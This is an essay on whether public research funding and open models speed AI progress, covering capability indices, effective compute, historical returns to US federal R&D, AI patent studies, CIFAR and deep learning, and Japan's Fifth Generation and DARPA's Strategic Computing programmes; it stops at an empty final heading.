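# Can public research funding and open models speed up AI progress? The evidence and the limits

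## What the pace of AI progress means and how public money could change it

Governments have funded artificial intelligence research since the 1950s. They give grants to university laboratories, buy computers for researchers to share and, more recently, support AI models that anyone can download. They do this partly in the hope that more research will give their country better AI sooner. It is hard to tell whether it does, because private firms build the leading models with their own money and would presumably continue without public programmes. The important question is how much sooner, if at all, a given capability arrives because of public funding.

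Modern AI systems are neural networks, large sets of numbers (parameters, or weights) that a computer adjusts step by step until the network does well on its training data. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in its training run, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given date.

### Measuring the pace

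A new benchmark starts hard, but within a year or two the best models get nearly full marks, so a single test can't track progress for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, therefore combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, its Capabilities Index. The units are arbitrary, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the pace increased from about 8 points a year to about 15 around April 2024. By late November 2026 the best score was 173. GPT-5.2 ranked second on its release in December 2025 and had fallen to 44th within a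 year, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page.

A high score doesn't mean that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two at the top of the index, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how models perform on tasks closer to real work. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that it predicts a model will complete half the time. In spring 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which draws on more than a hundred software tasks, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the true figure could be much higher. METR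 (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a revised set of tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or every 131 days since 2023.

Another way to measure progress is to track how much compute a model needs to reach a fixed score. If a result that took 100 units of training compute last year takes 33 today, methods have become three times as efficient. Epoch AI estimates this by combining the capability trend with data on how much compute went into each frontier model, then statistically separating the effects of more compute and better software. For language models, a common round figure is that the compute needed falls to about a third each year, though estimates vary widely.

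### Effective compute

The fixed-score measure leads to a useful piece of bookkeeping. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method gets from a given amount of training compute. Multiply the two, taking efficiency relative to some base year, and the result is effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

A model trained on 10 units of compute, with methods three times as efficient as the base year's, therefore counts as 30 units. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the growth rates of compute and efficiency add.

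In a hypothetical case where training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year, a logarithmic rate of ln 5 + ln 3 = 2.71. If public research lifted efficiency growth from 3x to 3.3x, which would be a remarkable result for any programme, the rate would rise to ln 5 + ln 3.3 = 2.80, about 3.5% faster. A level of effective compute that would have taken twelve months to reach would then arrive just under two weeks early.

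A single discovery that made training 10% more efficient would bring later models forward by just under two weeks, but it wouldn't change the pace after that. Growth of 3.3x assumes a discovery of that size every year, in addition to the progress that would have happened anyway. Even then, the lead after five years would be only about two months.

This effect is too small to detect in the index. Assuming for convenience that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, a 3.5% speed-up would raise its growth from 14 points a year to 14.5. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, the leading model of April 2026, runs from 159 to 165, which is much wider than that half-point difference. A steady trend or a jump in the index after a new research programme is therefore no evidence of whether the programme worked. Judging the effect of public money requires following particular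 ideas, people and models.

The identity's weakness is that it treats the two factors as separate. Some innovations are scale-dependent (their benefit grows with training compute), and researchers need compute to find new methods. How much each factor contributed to past progress is disputed. The identity is still good enough for asking which factor a policy affects.

### Three levers

Public money has three main levers: research grants, public compute, and support for the open release of models.

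A grant typically pays a professor and a few doctoral students to try an idea with no obvious customer. Any laboratory can use the published idea if it works, and the students leave with training that firms want even if it doesn't. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, credits federally funded academic laboratories with the techniques of deep learning (training networks of many layers) and reinforcement learning (training by reward) in its issue brief *AI innovation*, and describes trained people as a second product of the same money. New ideas and trained people both affect algorithmic efficiency, but slowly.

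Public compute is computing capacity that governments pay for and allot to researchers or firms. The Atlantic Council cites a Stanford report in which academics with any access to AI chips typically have between one and eight, while industry researchers may have thousands. The United States started the National AI Research Resource in 2024, in partnership with companies, to narrow that gap. Public compute lets its users run more experiments. It does not count as training compute in the identity, because frontier training runs take place on the firms' own machines. A method that works on eight chips may well fail on eight thousand, and a researcher who can test at a size in between finds out earlier which ideas are worth a large run.

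Governments can support open release by paying for a training run, giving machine time to a group that promises to publish, or requiring openness in the terms of a grant. Outsiders can then test the model in ways its makers did not think of and build tools that others reuse. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. They also cited a GitHub report of nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, almost double the year before. They concede that few studies have examined the economic effect, and they argue partly by analogy with open-source software. Counts of projects and downloads don't show whether open release led anyone to a better training method.

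### Degrees of openness

"Open" can describe very different kinds of release. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, or trained parameters, and users send requests and receive answers. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. A fully open model also includes its training data and training code. Özcan and colleagues point out that many releases advertised as open contain little beyond the weights, so outsiders cannot reproduce the model from scratch.

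Whether developers release a full model or only its weights affects what research is possible. With the weights, a university group can adapt a model to a new task, study its internals, or shrink it to run on cheaper hardware. To learn why a training method works, the group would want to repeat the training with one thing changed, which requires the data and code. A firm has little commercial reason to release those, because competitors would want them too. That makes fully open models a more natural use of public money than open weights, which several companies already give away.

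Unlike the other policy tools, open release is also irreversible. A ministry that can cut a grant or reassign a computer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Özcan and colleagues note that licence terms forbidding certain uses are hard to enforce.

### What would have happened anyway

Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the public money. Suppose a grant produces a better training method in 2027, and a company would have found the same method in 2029. The additional part is having the method two years earlier and whatever people did with it in that time, not the method itself. Official accounts of research programmes tend to list the discoveries but leave out how much sooner the funding produced them.

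Public money can also displace private effort, which economists call crowding out. If a government spends $100 on research and firms respond by spending $40 less, total research spending rises by only $60, but if firms see new openings and add $40, it rises by $140. Displacement can happen even if no firm decides to cut back, because skilled researchers and advanced chips are scarce in the short run. A new programme may mostly raise salaries and prices, or move the same people between institutions.

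CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, a short piece from another Washington think tank, takes the optimistic view that public and private research are complements: government pays for early ideas and industry develops them, so public research draws in private investment. The piece gives historical examples of federal funding, from the first AI program to early chatbots, but it doesn't estimate what firms would have done otherwise, so it doesn't show that the public money was needed. This division of labour also may not hold now that several firms do basic AI research, when hardly any did before.

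The better argument is about spillovers, the benefits of research that go to people who did not pay for it. A firm that discovers a cheaper way to train models captures only some of the gain, and rivals and customers get the rest, so firms tend to invest less in such research than its total value would justify. CSIS makes this argument, citing interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), cybersecurity and privacy as examples. These are sensible things to fund, but most of this work would not raise a capability index, so one can fully accept the case for public spending and still expect little change in the pace of AI progress.

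The pace of progress that public funding would be compared against is also changing. In November 2026, after eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data, METR reported that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to the passages quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic using its own AI in research, and it allows an overall range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of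 the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

If the estimate is roughly right, faster private research shortens the lead that public funding can provide. A grant that would have put a method two years ahead of private discovery puts it only about one year ahead once private research moves twice as fast. Academics can use AI tools too, but the systems behind Anthropic's recent gains include models the company has not released.

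### Moving the frontier and catching up with it

Much of what people call AI progress is catch-up progress, which means reaching an already achieved level of capability with less compute or money. It can matter a great deal to a university or a small country, even when the best model in the world has not improved. In July 2026, for instance, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored 157 on the Epoch index, a level that frontier models had passed in March.

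The index and the time horizon track progress at the frontier when they include only the best models. The compute needed for a fixed score, however, falls each time a new model reproduces an existing capability with less compute. A government could therefore fund a model that matches last year's leader at a tenth of the cost and correctly report a tenfold gain in efficiency, without bringing any new capability closer.

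Catching up can still speed up progress at the frontier if the leaders adopt the cheaper method and spend the savings on a larger training run, or if they work faster because a competitor is close behind. Showing that either happened requires separate evidence of how particular firms behaved.

### The scale of the money

US federal spending on non-defence AI research was roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to CSIS, and the Atlantic Council says it has stayed near that level for four years. A national commission recommended in 2021 that it reach $16 billion by fiscal year 2025. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, which is about 220 times the federal figure.

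Capital spending goes on buildings, chips and power equipment, much of it to serve paying customers, while the federal money goes largely on research. But the ratio between them suggests that public money could plausibly act on efficiency rather than compute. In the hypothetical case above, raising compute growth from 5x to 5.5x would speed up the total by the same amount as raising efficiency growth from 3x to 3.3x. If a tenth more compute meant a tenth more capital spending, it would cost over $70 billion in 2026 alone, about 22 times the federal research budget. For a method that makes training a tenth more efficient, the only cost is finding it, and it then works on everyone's chips. But publicly funded researchers would have to find such methods before the firms did, on a $3.3 billion budget spread over every kind of AI research.

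## Federal research appropriations and productivity since 1947

A $3.3 billion budget is too small for economists to separate its effect on AI from the general trend. Federal research as a whole is easier to study, because Congress has raised and cut its funding sharply since the 1940s and the effects have had decades to appear. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) used those swings to estimate how research and development (R&D) budgets affect productivity across the American economy. They measured total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. If a factory makes 2% more with the same workers and machines, its total factor productivity has risen by 2%.

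### Why the plain correlation misleads

US productivity growth slowed after the late 1960s, around the time that public investment in research slowed too. But private research and public infrastructure had also grown faster before the 1970s, and either could explain the slowdown. The economy can also affect the research budget, because a boom gives the government more money to spend and a recession may bring a stimulus package that includes research grants. A promising technology can attract public money while raising productivity by itself, which would be a serious problem in any study of AI. If a government doubles its AI budget because the field is already advancing quickly, rapid progress will follow whether or not the money helped.

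Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, plot ten-year changes in productivity against ten-year changes in public R&D capital, the accumulated value of past research spending after depreciation. An extra 1% of capital is associated with 0.17% higher productivity, even after they allow for earlier trends. They estimate that the direct causal effect is 0.11%, about a third lower.

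### From budget changes to productivity

To separate cause from correlation, Fieldhouse and Mertens looked for budget changes unrelated to the state of the economy. They collected the R&D appropriations (Congress's permission to spend) of the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation from 1947 to 2019. These agencies account for around 90% of federal research spending. Appropriations are a better measure than spending because agencies often spend the money years after Congress approves it, and by then firms and universities already expect it.

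The researchers counted 257 large changes in federal research appropriations, defined as rises of at least 5% in a year or cuts of at least 2.5%, after inflation. They read budgets, speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had made each one. They set aside 46 as responses to the economy, such as the health research money in the 2009 stimulus. Most of the others were tied to a long-term mission, as with the creation of NASA after Sputnik or Nixon's "war on cancer".

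Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates were almost the same when they used every change in appropriations, so all this reading made little difference. The business cycle was evidently not the main problem. Promising technologies are harder to rule out as a source of bias. Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that Sputnik showed Americans both that they were behind and that spaceflight was feasible. Fieldhouse and Mertens try to control for this with the stock returns of high-tech, manufacturing and health firms, assuming that investors notice a promising technology early. The control would fail for a technology whose promise investors had missed.

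They then ran a separate regression for each horizon h, from 0 to 60 quarters after the budget change. In simplified form:

productivity(t + h) = c(h) + γ(h) × z(t) + earlier conditions + error

Here z(t) is the budget change in quarter t, divided by the existing stock of R&D capital. The coefficient γ(4) measures how much higher productivity is one year after a budget rise than earlier conditions would predict, and γ(40) measures the same difference after ten years. Plotting γ(h) against h shows how the effect builds up, with no need to assume a lag.

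The table gives the results for a rise in nondefence appropriations big enough to lift total government R&D capital by 1% at its peak.

| Outcome | Response |
|---|---|
| Public research spending | Little change for six quarters, peak after about six years |
| Number of researchers | Up to 0.5% higher, mostly after three to eight years |
| New PhDs in science and engineering | Clearly higher after seven or eight years, by over 1% at around ten |
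| Patents, weighted by their stock-market value | Up to 2% higher, mainly between years seven and thirteen |
| Business productivity | No clear change for several years, about 0.2% higher by year fifteen |

### The return on a dollar

Part of that 0.2% comes from side effects. State and local governments built more schools, roads and water systems after federal research budgets rose, so Fieldhouse and Mertens subtracted an estimate of what those contributed. That left the figure of 0.11% more productivity for each extra 1% of R&D capital. Government R&D capital averaged about 6% of GDP, which gives a rough annual return:

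return = 0.11 × (output ÷ R&D capital) ≈ 0.11 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 1.8

An extra dollar of research capital adds about $1.80 to output each year, before depreciation of about 16%. The paper's more reliable specifications give returns of 140% to 210%, a narrower range than the 150% to 300% in its first version, from 2023. The paper attributes about a fifth of postwar business productivity growth to nondefence public research.

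These returns are far above the 12.4% that the Congressional Budget Office estimates for public infrastructure, and well above the 55% that an earlier study found for private research. One likely reason is that 34% of nondefence research spending goes to basic research, compared with 6% of private research spending.

The precision of the estimate depends heavily on the space race, a single episode in one country. Leaving out NASA's budgets lowers one of the direct estimates of the return only from 171% to 160%, but widens its 95% interval to between 62% and 401%. Dropping the years around 1960 also makes the result only marginally significant.

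As Clancy explains, Arnaud Dyèvre's 2024 study of individual firms used patents to work out which public research was relevant to each firm. A solar-panel maker, for example, should gain when the Department of Energy is patenting solar technology. In just over 7,000 observations of firms in different years, a 1% rise in government R&D was associated with about 0.024% higher productivity five years later. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.11%, because it concerns annual funding and not the accumulated stock. Patents are also only a rough guide to what a firm works on, and firms can gain from research outside their own field. Dyèvre attributes about a third of the postwar productivity slowdown to falling public research, while Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute a fifth to a quarter. These similar results from very different methods make it fairly credible that public research raises productivity,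 though the exact return remains uncertain.

Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting productivity gain from bigger defence research budgets within fifteen years, but their estimates were too imprecise to establish whether the effect was positive. Secrecy slows the spread of military research, and on average 86% of the money has gone to development, mostly of weapons, and only 14% to basic or applied research. The benefits may also take longer than fifteen years to appear.

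### What the lag means for AI

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised much larger research budgets for the National Science Foundation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy's Office of Science. Authorisation doesn't provide money, and Congress soon appropriated less than the act allowed. In Fieldhouse and Mertens's model, full funding would raise public R&D capital by nearly 2% by fiscal year 2028. Multiplying that by 0.11 gives a productivity gain of 0.19%, worth over $40 billion of output in that year. The extra research would cost about $33 billion over a decade. When they include indirect effects and use the lags seen in past budgets, the gain is 0.2–0.4% after seven years or more. This gain is a one-time rise in the level of productivity, not an increase in growth every year.

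On that schedule, a budget that Congress passes in 2026 would have its full effect in 2033 at the earliest. If the Epoch index kept rising by 14 points a year, it would gain 98 points by then, nearly five times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A programme designed around the problems of 2026 could easily produce its best results after firms had solved those problems or abandoned the methods that caused them.

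The full lag may not apply to AI, though. Part of it is the time businesses take to adopt new technology, whereas an AI laboratory can try a published training method within weeks. Appropriating money, setting up projects and training people would still take years. The number of researchers rises only about three years after funding increases, and the number of new PhDs takes more than twice as long, so funders of doctoral students have to guess what the field will need in the 2030s. Money for machine time, which the current national computing programmes provide, could work faster because it goes to people who already have the skills.

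### Public money in AI patents

In *The direction of technical change in AI and the trajectory effects* (2021), Iori, Martinelli and Mina looked for the influence of US government funding in 114,670 AI patents from 1976 to 2019. They counted a patent as government-funded if a public body owned it (929 patents) or if its text acknowledged federal support (3,597 patents). The Department of Defense had supported nearly half of the patents that acknowledged federal support, and the Navy, Army and Air Force owned 63% of the publicly owned patents.

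Defence money has played a very large part in public funding for AI, and it has no reliable return in the economy-wide data. That result may not hold for AI research, because a defence grant to a university speech laboratory usually leads to published work, while weapons development usually doesn't. But nobody can simply apply the 140–210% return to the history of AI funding either.

Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so citations form chains from the oldest inventions to the newest. Iori and colleagues scored each patent by the number of complete chains that run through it:

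score = chains leading in × chains leading out

A patent with three citation chains leading in and four leading out scores 12 (3 × 4). This score is used instead of a plain citation count because later inventors may build on a patent without citing it directly. For example, two patents from the 1980s on hidden Markov models, a statistical method that transformed speech recognition, received fewer than 200 citations in thirty years.

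Government-funded patents scored 224% higher on average than others in the same technical field and at a similar stage of the network, after adjustment for the number of claims and inventors. Patents owned by public bodies scored even higher. The advantage of government-funded patents was largest early in a technology's development and shrank as the technology matured, which fits the idea that governments pay for early work and firms take over later.

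There are good reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. Government-backed patents generally did worse than others on ordinary citation counts. Iori and colleagues conclude that these counts miss long-run influence. They may be right, but their finding then depends on the choice of measure. The busiest chains run through speech recognition, so the score favours a field with a long patent history over methods that academics published without patenting, including much of the early work on neural networks.

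Agencies may also have picked areas that were already promising. Iori and colleagues matched funded patents with similar unfunded ones, and the funded patents still had an advantage. They also tried to isolate the effect of funding by using variation in defence patenting across technical fields. That produced a coefficient of 45.9 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 1.2 in the main analysis. Taken literally, this means public funding multiplies a patent's score more than a million billion times, so this check can't be working as intended. Even a perfect estimate of a patent's influence would not show how soon someone else would have had the same idea.

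### Following the people

Lane, Owen-Smith and Weinberg, in *Building better intelligence about investments in artificial intelligence*, propose tracking people instead of documents. They use UMETRICS, a database of the people and purchases that research grants pay for at more than 80 US campuses. It covers about 41% of federal R&D spending at universities. The database includes 3,143 lead researchers on National Science Foundation grants who had also presented at major AI conferences. Grant records connected these researchers to more than 46,000 other people, about two-thirds of them students and trainees. A pilot project in Ohio adds state employment records to show which firms hire these people and what they earn.

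So far this is a proposal with some early counts. The largest figure, more than 36 million American workers affected by AI research investments, covers everyone in the industries that employ AI researchers, and most of those workers may have nothing to do with AI. There is also no comparison group, and a student good enough to join a leading AI laboratory might have had the same career without the grant.

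A better test would compare laboratories that narrowly won a grant with those that narrowly missed one. A 2017 study by Sabrina Howell did this for small firms that applied to the Department of Energy. Fieldhouse and Mertens report that winning roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital. With the Ohio data, researchers could make the same comparison for AI trainees and the jobs they take.

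### From the whole economy to the AI frontier

Suppose Congress permanently doubled the $3.3 billion federal budget for nondefence AI research, and the extra money earned the 171% return. With 16% depreciation a year, the additional research capital would level off at $3.3 billion ÷ 0.16, or about $21 billion. It would then add about $35 billion a year to output, just over 0.1% of the $26 trillion US economy in 2022. That would be an excellent investment, but there are several reasons to doubt that the calculation applies to AI.

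The 171% return is an average over seven decades, and the biggest budget changes went to space and health. The return on the money added by doubling an AI budget could be much lower, because agencies try to fund the best proposals first and additional money would tend to go to weaker ones. It could also be higher, if good AI proposals are going unfunded. Fieldhouse and Mertens warn that 75-year averages may be a poor guide to the future, partly because other economists have found that research in general has become less productive.

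Productivity also differs from capability. Hospitals could produce all $35 billion by making better use of existing models, without any advance at the frontier. A new model can also raise the index long before firms learn to use it profitably.

In the postwar data, government and business R&D capital were about the same size, each between 6% and 7% of GDP. In AI, private spending now far exceeds the federal research budget. This makes a university's cheaper training method more valuable, because firms can apply it to much larger training runs, but it also makes the university less likely to find the method first. The historical return doesn't show which effect is stronger, because it comes from a period when public and private R&D capital were about equal.

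Tania Babina and colleagues studied sharp cuts in federal research funding at 22 US universities between 2001 and 2017. According to Fieldhouse and Mertens's summary of the study, researchers whose fields lost money published less, especially highly cited work, and fewer high-tech start-ups came out of their laboratories. They produced more patents, though less cited ones, as private funders with different incentives replaced public money. If AI research responds in the same way, a federal cut would reduce the published work that everyone can use, even if companies made up the money.

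## Neural-network grants and the Fifth Generation project

Statistical estimates of the return on public research average over very different ways of spending the money. In AI, for example, governments gave small grants over several decades to academics who worked on neural networks, usually without a product in mind. In the 1980s, Japan and the United States also set up large directed programmes to build intelligent machines. The grants contributed to methods that today's leading models still use, while both programmes missed their main goals. However, this comparison is biased in favour of the grants, because people looked for them only after the methods had worked.

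### Public money behind deep learning

Backpropagation calculates how to adjust a neural network's weights. It compares the network's output with the right answer and passes the error back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known with a 1986 paper in *Nature*. They thanked two funders, the US Navy's Office of Naval Research and a private charity called the System Development Foundation.

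The public share was larger in reinforcement learning. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed many of its basic methods at the University of Massachusetts from the late 1970s, with money from the Air Force and later the National Science Foundation. One of these methods, temporal-difference learning, lets a program learn before it knows the final result. If a game-playing program rates its position as poor but rates its position a move later as good, it raises its estimate for the earlier position.

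Convolutional networks came more from industry. They apply the same small pattern detector to every part of an image, so they don't have to learn to recognize an edge separately in each part. Kunihiko Fukushima built a forerunner in 1980 at the laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. In 1989, Yann LeCun used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes at AT&T's Bell Laboratories.

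Canada's contribution came largely through CIFAR, an institute that pays academics at different universities to work on a shared question. Its first programme, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Society, began in 1983 and included Hinton. According to CIFAR's *40 Years*, the programme's main contributions over the next decade were in computer vision and knowledge representation (storing facts so that a program can reason with them). This was mostly mainstream AI. CIFAR committed to neural networks in 2004, when few computer scientists still took them seriously. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others proposed a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton went on to lead (CIFAR, 2024).

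CIFAR funds its programmes for five years at a time, mainly with federal and provincial money, and renews most of them at least once, according to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*. Members also had ordinary grants, many from NSERC, Canada's research council for science and engineering. The neural-network programme can't have cost much, because neural networks were only one of many subjects that CIFAR supported, and an evaluation by the Government of Canada (2022) put its whole core budget at about C$21 million a year. At that rate, the core budget for the eight years from 2004 to 2012 would total C$168 million.

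The networks also needed examples to learn from. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues built ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, first at Princeton and then at Stanford. They took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words that US agencies had funded for years, and paid people over the internet to check the labels. Li later recalled failing to win the federal grants she applied for, though ImageNet now appears in arguments for public funding. The 2009 paper that introduced ImageNet lists Google and Microsoft as her funders, although a co-author had a National Science Foundation grant.

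From 2010 the ImageNet team ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses for each photograph, and an error meant all five were wrong. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, entered a convolutional network later known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The previous year's winner had an error rate of 25.8%, so the older methods had stopped improving. Within a few years nearly everyone in computer vision had switched to neural networks.

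### Whether deep learning would have come anyway

Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in under a week on two graphics processors (GPUs), which Nvidia sold to people who played video games. LeCun's network of 1989 had fewer than 10,000 weights and learned from about 7,300 images. AlexNet had 60 million weights, roughly 6,000 times as many, and learned from 1.2 million images, roughly 165 times as many. The basic design had changed much less. If deep learning mainly needed GPUs and online photographs, larger grants in 1990 would have done little to speed it up, because gamers and internet users paid for both.

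The ideas also depended less on particular people than is usually thought. Seppo Linnainmaa published the calculation behind backpropagation in Finland in 1970, Paul Werbos described it in his Harvard thesis in 1974, and LeCun found a version of it in France in 1985. By 2011 Dan Cireşan and his colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, were winning image-recognition contests with convolutional networks trained on GPUs. If the Toronto team had not competed in 2012, someone else would probably have produced a similar result within a year or two.

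But most of these people worked in publicly supported institutions too. Without Canada's grants the field would have lost one strong group, whereas with no public support anywhere it would have lost most of the people who knew how to make neural networks work. Their knowledge mattered because deep networks were hard to train and much of the craft was unwritten. Large internet companies had more computers and photographs than any university, but they weren't the first to make deep networks work well. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor, helped start Google's own deep-learning project in 2011.

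Hinton said of Canada that "I would never have moved here" without CIFAR. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2019) quoted the remark after Ontario had dropped a five-year agreement to give the institute C$4 million a year. Hinton was defending a funder that had just lost money, but his claim is plausible. It supports the view that CIFAR brought the research to Canada, which is a good reason for Canadians to pay for it, but Hinton would presumably have gone on studying neural networks wherever he lived.

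It seems reasonable to guess that progress would have come a year or two later without CIFAR, and perhaps five or more years later without any public grants for neural networks. These estimates can't be tested, because we can't observe what would have happened without the funding.

### Japan's bet on logic

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 with a much more definite idea of how to reach AI. Its planners thought intelligent software would mainly draw conclusions from stored knowledge, so they wanted computers designed for logical inference instead of arithmetic. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), they planned to build large parallel machines (computers with many processors working at once) and base all their software on logic programming, particularly the language Prolog.

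A Prolog programmer writes down facts and rules. Given that Aiko is Ken's parent, that Ken is Yumi's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the system can prove that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent. It looks for a rule that could establish the claim and tries to prove each of the rule's conditions. If one fails, it goes back and tries another rule. A hard problem has an enormous number of such paths, so having hundreds of processors explore them at the same time seemed natural.

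Processors that work simultaneously have to coordinate, and Prolog wasn't designed for that. The project's research centre, ICOT, moved to "committed choice" languages, in which the system runs the first rule whose opening test succeeds and discards the alternatives. This made parallel programs much easier to run, but it gave up automatic search through the alternatives, which had been one of Prolog's main attractions.

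The Fifth Generation project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). At its peak, in fiscal year 1991, it had a budget of ¥7.2 billion, with 90 people at ICOT and another 500 at contractors, according to *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994). The report also describes a two-year extension at ¥1.3 billion a year.

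ICOT built what it had set out to build. It produced five models of parallel inference machine, one with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, credited the machines with 100 million logical inferences a second and ranked ICOT's work with the best in the world. Its researchers also wrote an operating system, a legal reasoning program and a theorem prover that settled some open problems in algebra. The prover's speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors, which was impressive because nobody can predict how such a search will branch.

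All the major software ran only on these machines, and hardly anyone had one. ICOT spent the extension rewriting it for ordinary Unix computers. Uchida reports that the new version reached 3.7 million inferences a second on a single DEC machine. In theory, 27 of those would have matched the 100 million that Tärnlund had praised, although connecting them would have reduced the speed somewhat. Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, had already suggested a comparison with standard hardware and asked whether ICOT needed to build five machines.

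Manufacturers of ordinary processors had a large market, so they could afford to improve their designs every year. According to *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009), fast single processors also had an advantage because data travelled slowly between the processors of a parallel machine. Japanese computer companies declined to turn ICOT's hardware into products. A MITI committee concluded that the research was good but too far from the market for companies to commercialise within a few years.

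Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the project was basic research to benefit the international community and that industrial competitiveness was never its goal. That is hard to accept fully, because *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* describes the project as an attempt to boost Japan's computer industry, and *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) quotes a description of its aim as leapfrogging IBM. Basic research was part of the plan, but it became the sole justification only after the commercial hopes had failed.

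### The American programme

Alarm about the Japanese project helped DARPA, the US defence research agency, get money from Congress for its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, traced just over $1 billion of spending through 1993. The programme's founders imagined that better chips would lead to faster parallel computers, which would run AI software good enough for military use. DARPA promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy a battle management system.

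About 60% of the money went to industry, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Federal funding for AI research, including the programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. That year, DARPA spent $36 million on basic AI research.

The results were very uneven. Speech recognition met or exceeded its goals, and by 1989 one system could recognise a thousand-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94% accuracy. The Navy got two useful planning programs. But nobody managed to build the general-purpose expert system DARPA had counted on, a program that would apply a specialist's rules and that engineers could adapt to any subject. Computer vision also fell short. DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant, and by the early 1990s it had quietly shifted its goal from machine intelligence to faster computers.

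Part of the explanation is poor management. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, none of which lasted long. They also make a more general argument, which I find persuasive in the light of the Japanese case, 

about what a plan can achieve. The engineers of the Apollo programme could work to a schedule because they already had most of the components or knew how to make them. Strategic Computing depended on components that nobody had invented, and its managers could not schedule the inventions.

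Several start-ups sold expensive computers designed for LISP, the main AI programming language of the time. Cheaper general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others soon undercut these machines too, and the market for them collapsed, according to the National Research Council. Some of DARPA's parallel computers did better, especially a series that Intel built around its own commercial processors. GPUs later succeeded as specialised chips for AI partly because they already had a mass market in games.

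### People and skills

Defenders of the Fifth Generation project often point to the people it trained. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, argues that most foreign observers missed its success in training a generation of computer scientists. ICOT put engineers from competing companies in the same building, gave them email and encouraged them to publish abroad, all of which was unusual in Japanese industry in the early 1980s. Some of these engineers earned doctorates or left their employers for universities, when many Japanese engineers expected to stay with one company for life. Uchida counts about 30 researchers who moved to major universities between fiscal years 1991 and 1993. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, thought the project's international contacts would be extremely important for Japan's future in information technology.

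This is a real benefit, but there is little evidence for its size. Tick had worked at ICOT, and he calls his own opinions on these effects unsubstantiated. If the goal was training, thirty academics is also few for $417 million. Ordinary grants and fellowships train people too, without the cost of five experimental computers. Tick recommended a permanent research institute that would have the same social effects without pressure to deliver advanced products on a deadline.

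The American programme can be defended on similar grounds. It paid for equipment and graduate students, and it supported MOSIS, a service that manufactured chips from university researchers' designs. It also helped fund some neural-network research. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University trained a small network called ALVINN to steer a van, partly with Strategic Computing money. Open-ended grants and directed programmes therefore overlapped more than the budgets suggest.

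### Successes chosen afterwards

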